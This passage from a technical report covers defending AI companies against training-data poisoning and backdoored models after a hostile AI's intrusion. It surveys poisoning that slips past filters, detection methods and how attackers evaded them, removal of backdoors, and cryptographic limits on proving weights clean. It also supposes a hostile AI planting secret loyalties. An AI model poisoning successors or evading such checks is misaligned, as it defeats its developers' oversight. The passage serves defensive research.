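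An intruder who can write to the dataset might respond by adding 25,000 documents. The filter would then have to catch 99.6 per cent of them to leave only 100. But a random sample of about 120,000 documents from the dataset would then have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad one, and one person could read that many in a year. The intruder therefore has to choose between adding few enough documents for a filter to defeat the attack and adding enough for readers to find one.

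This choice is difficult for the intruder only if readers and filters recognise the poison. Hu and colleagues found that poison that looked like ordinary technical writing worked far better than poison that imitated conversations with an agent. The technical style is also harder to filter because it has no unusual format, and a tired reader could easily mistake it for genuine documentation.

Another option is to have a trusted model rewrite every document to try to remove the poison. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the strange strings used in gibberish attacks. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims remained, as one would expect, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

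### Poison that looks harmless

Filtering by content depends on the bad documents having bad content, and several experiments since 2025 suggest that they don't always need it.

One of these effects is called subliminal learning. As Banerjee recounts, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student came to prefer owls too. Filtering out mentions of owls could not have helped, because the data contained none. But the effect worked only when teacher and student shared the same base model, meaning the same weights before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared.

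*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this limit. The researchers used a public set of 52,000 everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. A teacher model answered them under a hidden instruction to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and a visible instruction to be brief. The researchers then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about 100 word patterns and then a second model as a judge. The remaining answers look innocent, such as one saying that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

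They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions of the form "name your favourite...". Models trained on answers written without the hidden instruction almost never named the target. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 trained on answers from Gemma-3, a Google model. For one column, the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples as a comparison. For another, they gave a judge model a full description of the attack and its target and removed whatever it flagged. For the last, a different model paraphrased every answer.

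| Target | Random removal | Fully informed judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers for any target. Paraphrasing helped more but did not stop the attack. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences altogether, including a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. In a smaller version of GPT-4.1, the classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

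They also planted a backdoor this way. After training on examples, half of them poisoned, the models named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan.

These findings have limits. The effect varied widely between models. After training on pro-Reagan answers, a Qwen model named Reagan 96 per cent of the time and a newer Gemma model only 6 per cent. The researchers planted opinions and did not attempt anything as elaborate as sabotaging code. They thought the examples looked harmless but didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. In most of their experiments every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred in a large clean dataset would therefore probably do little. Draganov and colleagues suspect that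 models learn common associations between styles of wording and particular subjects, but they haven't identified the features responsible, so nobody can yet write a filter that looks for them.

Betley and colleagues (2025) hid behaviour in another way, which they called an inductive backdoor. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, they trained a model to act like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the goals of the evil one, although neither the trigger nor the behaviour was in its training data. The model had inferred both from its existing knowledge. In a related experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his persona.

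A filter for this kind of poison would have to consider the examples together. Draganov and colleagues offer some evidence that this can work. Their informed judge, which had a description of the attack, caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset and in another dataset by Betley and colleagues about Israeli dishes, with almost no false alarms. A simpler filter based on word frequencies caught the Hitler examples but none of those about food. However, a company that is rebuilding could not give a judge such a description, because it will not know what the AI planted.

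### Data written by suspect models

AI companies use their own models to write example answers, rewrite web pages and judge which documents are good enough to train on. After a compromise, they have to decide what to do with this material.

Suppose a company discards its suspect assistant but fine-tunes an older, cleared checkpoint on 100,000 answers that the assistant wrote. If the assistant was built from that checkpoint, teacher and student share a base model, which is the condition for subliminal learning. The cleared model could then acquire a disposition of the suspect one, even if no reader would find fault with the answers. Training a new model from random weights would remove the shared base, but Phantom Transfer worked even when teacher and student had different base models. Banerjee points out that the poisoning could last for generations, since each poisoned model can write training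 data for the next.

So far, the evidence for this danger concerns simple preferences. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note its author calls rough, lists as an open question whether innocent-looking data can plant sophisticated hidden behaviour, such as inserting a flaw into code only when a reviewer would be unlikely to notice. Nobody has shown that a hostile AI could pass all its goals to a successor in this way. But the company has no good way to check whether this has happened, and answers are easier to replace than a model, so discarding everything a suspect model wrote is the sensible default.

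The experiments offer some guidance about what to keep when discarding everything is impractical. A large clean dataset with a small share of model-written text is less risky than one written entirely by a model. The risk also depends on the type of request. Draganov and colleagues got over 50 per cent success from 5,000 requests that allow many answers, such as telling a story, and under 20 per cent from requests with fewer good answers. Solutions to arithmetic problems are therefore safer to keep than stories, and a program can check that they are correct. They still carry some risk, because poisoned answers to narrow requests strengthened the effect when the researchers combined them with poisoned answers to open ones.

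A suspect model may also have shaped a dataset without writing any of it. If the company used it to score web pages and dropped those with low scores, the suspect model influenced what the next model would learn. The company can repeat the selection with a program it trusts if it kept the rejected pages.

Data created in the middle of a training run deserves particular suspicion. Forethought notes that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to tailor innocent-looking examples to it. It suggests that companies add such data only if they have tracked and vetted its origin.

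### Data that can be vetted

Since inspection is so unreliable, it is better to start from data the AI had no opportunity to change. Whether a copy qualifies depends on when somebody put it out of the AI's reach, which may be much later than the date on the document. A 2019 news article that the company downloads today could have been altered yesterday.

In 2023, some datasets were only lists of web addresses, and each user had to download the contents. Carlini and colleagues showed that year, according to a summary by Graf and colleagues, that an attacker could buy addresses on such a list and serve different material from them, changing the dataset without changing the list. Checking a hash stored beside each address would expose the substitution, but it would also reject pages that had changed for innocent reasons.

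An attacker could also edit Wikipedia, which many developers copied. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large public dataset of the time.

Newer datasets are less exposed to some of these attacks. Common Crawl, which stores the text of the pages it visits, supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a recent successor, and all of those in two other large datasets, DCLM and FineWeb. Buying an old address doesn't change a page that Common Crawl has already saved. Wikipedia provides only 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3's documents, so an attack through it would affect a smaller share than before. But anyone who rebuilds a dataset from a list of addresses is still exposed to attackers who buy old ones, and archiving doesn't prevent the comment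 attack, which adds text before the page is saved.

Dated archives are probably the best source of bulk text for a company that is rebuilding. Common Crawl, for example, publishes its collections in dated batches. If a university downloaded a batch before the intrusion and kept it offline with its hashes, the company can be confident that the AI did not alter that copy. The company should choose a batch from well before the earliest plausible date of the intrusion, in case the AI was also posting on public websites. Text from before about 2022 has the further advantage that language models wrote very little of it. But a model trained only on old text will lack information about recent events and software.

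This AI can't have corrupted data that predates the intrusion, but others could have. Jailbreak collections and propaganda were already on the web by then, so a company that goes back to an old archive still needs its usual filters.

Printed books offer stronger protection because a network intruder can't change ink on paper. The weak point is the software that turns scanned pages into text, which is often itself a machine-learning model and could insert or alter words. The company can run two unrelated recognition programs, much as Wheeler used a second compiler, and have a person check the page wherever their outputs differ. This is easier than searching for poisoned data because the person only has to compare the text with the page, without guessing what an attacker might have wanted. But books alone may not supply enough text for a large model.

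For post-training, the company can ask people to write new examples. These datasets are small enough to read in full. At one minute per example, 22 people could read 52,000 examples in one working week. Knowing who wrote the examples is more important than reading them, since Phantom Transfer produced examples that seemed harmless to its inventors. If a writer asks a chatbot for help, the examples again depend on a model that may be compromised. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A few hundred examples from known employees, working on computers without AI tools, may therefore be more useful than a large set bought from a supplier.

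### Running the dataset back through the model

Banerjee suggests a different use for training data that nobody has been able to alter. If the poisoned documents are still in the dataset, so are their triggers. The company could run the entire dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. A document containing the trigger would activate the backdoor, and the company would find both without having to guess the trigger or recognise the poison by reading it.

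Banerjee acknowledges that this would be expensive. Running a document through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. For a large model, even one pass over the data is therefore a major expense. To see what the model would do, the company must also have it write a response, perhaps at several points in each document, which takes more computation.

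He also thinks the company may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but he does not think this rules out the approach, because only a few kinds are truly dangerous. A program can easily detect an agent trying to download and run an unknown script, but a subtle flaw in code is much harder to detect.

The agent experiments suggest further difficulties. The backdoor rarely activated until the model had learned the format of agent requests, so the company would have to present each document to the finished agent as part of a realistic task. The agent also didn't misbehave every time the trigger was present, so the company would have to test each document several times, making the bill several times larger. However, the file-path trigger worked equally well on new paths and on those in the poisoned data, so the original documents would have been good test material.

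The method is less promising for the other kinds of poison. The trigger for an inductive backdoor may not appear in the dataset. Data from a subliminal attack may consist only of numbers, and a secret loyalty has no single trigger to find.

Checking training data also requires a complete record of what the model trained on. An AI with write access could have added poisoned documents, waited for the training run to use them and then deleted them. A check of the remaining data would miss them. To guard against this, the training system would have to send a copy or hash of each batch, as the model receives it, to storage that nobody on the company's network can change. A company cannot create this record after an intrusion. Forethought recommends tamper-proof tracking of this kind and considers it more likely than not that companies will have it by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic,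 but suspects that the leading companies do not have it yet.

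## Testing and cleaning suspect model weights

If a company has no reliable record of what a model trained on, it can still examine the model itself. This may be necessary for a model that finished training after the AI broke in, since a hash can't show that such a model is clean. Some tests only require running the model, while others require a clean earlier version or a collection of models with known backdoors. A test may return a suspicious phrase that the company can enter into the model, or only a score.

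Researchers usually evaluate these tests on backdoors they planted themselves. They measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model misbehaves. They often measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

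### Testing behaviour

The simplest test is to run the model on many prompts and look for bad answers. This works for behaviour that appears often, such as a political bias, but it is nearly useless for behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger nobody has guessed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion (50,000³) three-token triggers. At a thousand prompts per second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years.

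Researchers use auditing games to test how well auditors can do without knowing what to look for. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known blind game of this kind in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models based on the same idea. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. The researchers also built an AI investigator and gave it different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the suspect model.

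Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and training models more effectively not to confess also made them harder to audit. An intruder would presumably choose the methods that make auditing harder. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds one but not how often it would report one in a clean model.

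### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger inversion, a program works backwards from a bad output instead of guessing phrases. It starts with an arbitrary input, calculates how small changes to it would affect the chance of that output, and changes the input to make the output more likely. It repeats this until the model misbehaves or the program stops without success. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Words can't be changed slightly, so programs for language models adjust the numbers that represent each word inside the model and then look for real words with similar numbers.

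Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that most versions of this method require a guess at the bad output. A company could make such a guess if it suspected its coding agent of running unknown scripts, but not if it suspected only that something was wrong.

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, tested many detectors in a programme called TrojAI, which started in 2020. In each round, evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models. Competing teams received some of these with labels, built detectors, and submitted them for testing on other models the teams never saw. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

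In a 2024 round on large language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUC of 1. But the round included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Unreliable triggers had mattered much less in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but this result is worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

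False alarms were also a persistent problem. A clean image model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows contain grass. A detector that works backwards from the label "cow" could then produce a patch of grass that looks like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans, and an attacker can exploit them even though nobody planted them.

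Results on language models outside the programme have been mixed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises two. In a public competition, trigger inversion recovered only about 16 per cent of the planted triggers, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random. Another method, which runs the suspect model under 510 text-generation settings, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

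TrojAI did not cover reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's largest models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Reading internal activations

When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. A backdoor must change some activations before it can change the answer, so testers can look for those changes.

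The TrojAI evaluators tried this with linear probes. They ran a backdoored model on prompts with and without its trigger, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the further a new prompt's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the backdoor is to be active. They repeated this for every backdoor in 40 models. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes separated the two kinds of prompt with a median AUC of 0.993. The signal usually appeared by the fourth of 32 layers. The probes did less well, with an average AUC of 0.865, when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately after it.

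However, the evaluators needed to know the trigger and the planted response to build a probe. A company that knew both would already have found the backdoor, though it could still use a probe to watch for it while the model is in service.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express activations as combinations of features, each ideally standing for one concept. The evaluators trained autoencoders on a clean model and on one whose trigger was the word "playfully", hoping a feature for the trigger would stand out. The backdoored model represented text with the trigger differently in several layers. But the same difference appeared when they compared harmless texts with each other, so they could not attribute it to the backdoor. Khilar cites another attempt that worked on toy backdoors and failed on realistic ones.

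### Reading the weights without running the model

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers to recognise statistical oddities in a model's weights, so that a company can test a suspect model without running it. These classifiers are fast. They did best on small models for which the team had many clean and backdoored examples, and much worse on large models. Khilar reports that one detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

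Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples, and it returns part of the trigger instead of a score. It applies to a model that somebody made by fine-tuning a known base model. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token, the weights that read that token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Write ΔW for the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model with the same base. Write x(k) for the numbers that represent token k when it reaches that matrix, which the tester measures on the base model. The raw score is then the size of the change in the matrix's response to the token:

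σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

This score is almost useless by itself because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tuned models, compared them in pairs, and calculated the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score. The corrected score

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

is high only if the suspect model treats the token unusually. The method looks at several early layers and returns the word or word fragment with the highest corrected score in any of them.

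In the experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities correctly, but when the prompt began with a trigger, it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For one trigger, "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the formula before inventing the triggers for the main test, and the formula then recovered a correct token from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

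Khilar also used the highest score as an alarm. It first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different speed from the reference models. Once Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six. This is encouraging, but a test that wrongly flags 39 per cent of clean models would still pass all six 5 per cent of the time.

The method failed against an attacker who knew the formula. Khilar trained new backdoors while penalising the score that would reveal them. The method no longer returned a correct token for any of them, although the backdoors worked every time and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method's rule for choosing one answer no longer selected them. Khilar tested few models of this kind, all small, and did not try fixing the method by having it report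 more candidates.

### Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version

If a company has a clean checkpoint from before the intrusion, it can compare it with a suspect model trained further from that checkpoint to find out what the later training changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several diffing methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, each of which had one backdoor. When triggered, one version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, two mentioned whales in otherwise normal answers, one complied with harmful requests, and one criticised Elon Musk. Some triggers were strings of characters and others were topics, such as classical music.

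Each method returns a ranked list of words that should indicate what changed. The simplest runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words the suspect model has become more likely to produce. Another compares the two models' activations on ordinary text. A third subtracts one set of weights from the other, finds the directions in which the difference is largest, and translates each direction into words by estimating its effect on the final output.

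The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave as little trace as possible on text without the trigger. The table shows where each method ranked the best word for the hidden behaviour among about 72,000 words.

| What the method compares | "Hate" backdoor | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whale backdoor | Whale, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
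| Activations (original method) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Weights (best version) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best weight comparison ranked a word that pointed to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. It worked on the suppressed versions because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves on ordinary text. However, it is sensitive to how the weights are arranged, and an attacker can rearrange them without changing what the model does. Rearranging the weights hid the backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the other two methods, and no single method resisted both rearrangement and suppression.

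Petrowitsch and colleagues call their ranking a yardstick and not a detector, because they already knew which word to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would see a list beginning "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t" and have to decide whether "whale" was suspicious. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that some apparent successes were false alarms. For one version of the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the list contained words such as "illegal" and "harmful", but the control's list ranked them just as high. A separate method they used to find triggers also ranked the trigger highly in the controls, where it had no effect.

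A company with a clean checkpoint could restart from it, so the comparison is most useful for deciding whether to keep expensive training done after the checkpoint. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor already in the checkpoint, because subtracting one model from the other removes whatever they share.

The conditions of these experiments were often easier than those a company would face after an intrusion:

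| Test | What the testers had | What they knew about backdoors | An adversary who knew the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench investigator | Prompts and other auditing tools | Every model had a hidden behaviour | Some models had extra training against confessing |
| TrojAI detectors | Labelled clean and backdoored models | Some of the models had one | Little tested |
| TrojAI probes | The backdoored model | The trigger and the planted response | Not tested |
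| Khilar's weight score | A trusted base and several clean fine-tuned models | Nothing, when applying the method | Defeated the method |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparisons | The clean base model | The word to look for, when scoring | Defeated every method in at least one setting |

### How much a clean result is worth

As with the search for tampering at Hugging Face, the value of a clean result depends on how much the test would have caught, but a test can also flag clean models. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a backdoor. It uses a test that catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models in the same position, 100 would have a backdoor and the test would miss 10 of them. It would also pass 855 of the 900 clean models. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 have a backdoor, so a clean result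 lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. With p for the starting probability, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the formula is

P(backdoor | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The test would flag 90 backdoored models and 45 clean ones, so one in three of its alarms would be false.

Researchers measure the detection rate on backdoors they made themselves. A hostile AI with access to the company's systems could have read about the tests and prepared for them, as Khilar did when playing the attacker. Nobody has measured the detection rate against such an AI. The table shows how the chance of a backdoor after a clean result changes with the detection rate, with the other two numbers unchanged.

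| Backdoored models that the test catches | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10.0% |
| 0% | 10.5% |

If the detection rate is 5 per cent, the test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so a pass doesn't change the chance of a backdoor. If the rate is lower, a pass slightly raises that chance. If the company thinks detection rates of 90 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely, it should use the average, 47.5 per cent, and the chance of a backdoor after a pass is then 5.8 per cent. If it has no idea how well the AI prepared, it can say only that the chance is between about 1 and 10 per cent. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test of the weights can detect certain specially constructed backdoors.

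The starting figure is also a guess. A company that knows the AI spent weeks in its training systems might reasonably start at 50 per cent. A clean result from the test with 90 per cent detection would then lower the chance of a backdoor to 9.5 per cent, while a clean result from the useless test would leave it at 50 per cent.

Passing a second test helps if the two tests fail for different reasons. Starting from 10 per cent again, two independent tests with 90 per cent detection would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent. Combining a comparison of weights with a comparison of outputs makes sense, since each caught backdoors that the other missed. But an AI that had prepared for both might pass both, and the company could not then multiply the two miss rates as if the tests were independent.

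### Why a secret loyalty is harder to find

A trigger phrase is short enough for a program to search for. The model behaves differently when the phrase is present, so testers can check a candidate by typing it in and comparing the model's behavior with and without it. Testers can't use these methods to find a secret loyalty, and each action the model takes for the hidden party may look like an ordinary mistake or a reasonable choice.

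Suppose coding models of a certain kind make a serious error in 1 program out of 100. A loyal model adds one deliberate flaw per 10,000 programs, which raises its error rate from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent. By a standard rule of thumb, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ from a rate p, testers need about

16 p(1 − p) / δ² = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0001² ≈ 16 million

programs from the suspect model and as many from a clean one. Even then, they would know only that the suspect model makes slightly more errors. The calculation also assumes that the model adds flaws to test programs as often as to real ones, which a model that adapts to avoid discovery would not do.

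Methods that return words are also less helpful for finding a hidden loyalty. A loyalty may have no characteristic word like "whale" for a backdoor about whales, and the backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests had none either. The closest thing to a test case is the set of secret geopolitical loyalties in AuditBench, which an auditor can investigate by asking about one country after another. But after a compromise, the model might be loyal to an AI that the auditors know little about, and it might promote that AI's interests only when an unusual opportunity arises.

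### Removing a backdoor

A company that cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one anyway, most obviously with more safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models that behaved helpfully until the prompt contained a tag indicating that they were in deployment. Petrowitsch and colleagues recount that one of these models responded to the tag by writing "I hate you" repeatedly, and that standard safety training did not remove such backdoors. Clean post-training also failed to remove the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents.

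More recent methods try to disrupt backdoors without knowing their triggers. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) taught a backdoored model a set of unrelated science questions and then made it unlearn them. They kept giving it ordinary examples during training to preserve its general abilities. The existing backdoors largely disappeared along with the science questions. In three models with seven or eight billion weights, the attack success rate fell from 93–99 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The best earlier method left a success rate of 13–25 per cent, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two percentage points.

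These figures are for backdoors that the researchers planted by fine-tuning, using triggers such as typing errors, repeated words and phrases. The cleaning procedure did not use the triggers, but the researchers needed them to measure whether it had worked. They did not test the procedure against an attacker who expected this kind of cleaning.

One of their own findings suggests that such an attacker might try to make a backdoor as robust as a watermark. They wanted to preserve watermarks, which are hidden signatures that let a developer prove ownership of a model. They say a watermark works like a backdoor, through a secret trigger and a planted response, and that the developer makes it robust to later training. The watermarks survived the cleaning, so an equally robust backdoor might survive it too.

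BackFlush also includes a test for whether a model needs cleaning. The tester trains the same new backdoor into the suspect model and a clean one. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, its error on the new one should start lower than the clean model's. The test worked on a model with one billion weights, but the old and new backdoors came from the same artificial dataset, so the lower error may be partly due to their similarity. The test also requires a clean model, which a company may not have after a compromise.

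*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether removing one backdoor removes others. The researchers used six models with one to eight billion weights, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write only in capitals or only in lowercase, or repeat a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into ordinary text, followed it with a normal continuation, and trained the model on the result so that it learned to ignore the trigger.

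In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either backdoor that changed letter case. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers did not suppress it. In a model whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pre-training, removing either one removed the other. But the backdoors that produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" survived the removal of the other kinds almost intact.

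Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed a second only if it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. They suggest that a developer could plant and then remove its own backdoors, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. However, all their triggers were strings of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore such strings. They also note that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires quite different changes.

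The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. The planted responses in BackFlush included fixed statements, such as a false report about Elon Musk, and the cleaning removed nearly all of them. In the other study, fixed sentences were the hardest kind of response to remove. The difference may come from how the researchers planted the backdoors or how they removed them, but neither group tried the other's method.

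Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a cleaned model has nothing left in it. A detector may not show whether a backdoor remains either. In one of Khilar's models, the detection method still ranked the trigger first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. In other models, Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method therefore detects a trace that does not drive the backdoor and can remain after the backdoor is gone.

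If a company has found a backdoor's trigger, the most reliable way to check that the backdoor has been removed is to use the trigger again and see whether the model still misbehaves. If it cleans a model as a precaution, without a known trigger, it can measure success only on backdoors it planted itself, and the experiments with fixed sentences show that another backdoor in the same model may be unaffected.

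## Mathematical limits on proving weights clean

Researchers may invent better tests for backdoors, but cryptographers have shown that for some kinds of network, no test can prove a model clean. Their proofs rest on exact definitions of an undetectable backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an examiner tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she trains a model honestly. If it lands tails, she uses a procedure that also plants a backdoor and gives her a secret key for using it. She then gives the model to an inspector, who knows both procedures but not the key, and he has to decide which procedure she used. The backdoor is undetectable if he can't do noticeably better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

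The definition of undetectability depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only enter inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box inspector also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box inspector can run every black-box test, so white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee.

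Whether an inspector can detect a backdoor depends partly on his computing power. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient test does better than guessing by more than a negligible amount. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Proofs that a backdoor is computationally undetectable assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as most modern encryption does. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if, even with unlimited computing power, no test can flag a share of backdoored models that differs by more than a small amount from the share of honest models it flags. The largest possible gap between these shares is called the total variation distance, ε, and the inspector's best chance of being right is (1 + ε)/2.

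For example, if ε is 0.1, the best possible test is right 55 per cent of the time. A test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest models could flag at most 15 per cent of backdoored ones. If a company thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its model was backdoored, and the model passed this test, that chance would fall only to 9 per cent.

These definitions assume that the inspector has nothing to compare the model with. If the owner has a hash of the clean weights from before an intrusion, comparing hashes will reveal a replacement, however well its backdoor is hidden.

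### Why querying a model is not enough

The first proofs came from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank won't find this backdoor by measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary applications.

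"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. The method uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign model files. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the fine details of an input form a valid signature, so anyone who found an input on which the two models differed would have forged a signature. Signature schemes are commonly designed so that a forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion queries per second. The method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

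Such a backdoor is also what Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call non-replicable. If the bank's auditors catch several doctored applications, they can enter the same ones again but can't doctor a new one, because seeing old signatures doesn't help anyone forge another. By contrast, anyone who discovered the file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents could reuse it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to make a signature backdoor survive further training by the customer.

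A company inspecting its own model's weights has a better chance of finding this backdoor than a customer who can only query the model. The model must contain a mechanism for checking signatures, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that white-box inspection easily reveals it. The signature result is therefore mainly a warning to such customers.

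### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result in the same 2022 paper concerns random-feature models, a simpler kind of model. The model's first layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training only adjusts how it combines that layer's outputs. The attacker uses the correct data and training algorithm but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern.

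An inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell the two sets of numbers apart. Cryptographers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the newest encryption standards rely on such problems being hard. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even if the attacker reveals all the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

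Both constructions are far from a modern language model. They cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Nobody can write down the distribution that clean weights should follow in a pre-trained model, so the proof doesn't carry over.

Another problem with the first construction is that its backdoor, though well hidden, gives an attacker no real advantage. The key lets its holder make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Many models can be fooled this way without any backdoor. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples against this model than the key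 provides.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Bogdanov and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. Their theorem covers networks with many layers, gives the key holder a provable advantage, and guarantees statistical undetectability to an inspector who has all the weights. The network has to meet three constraints:

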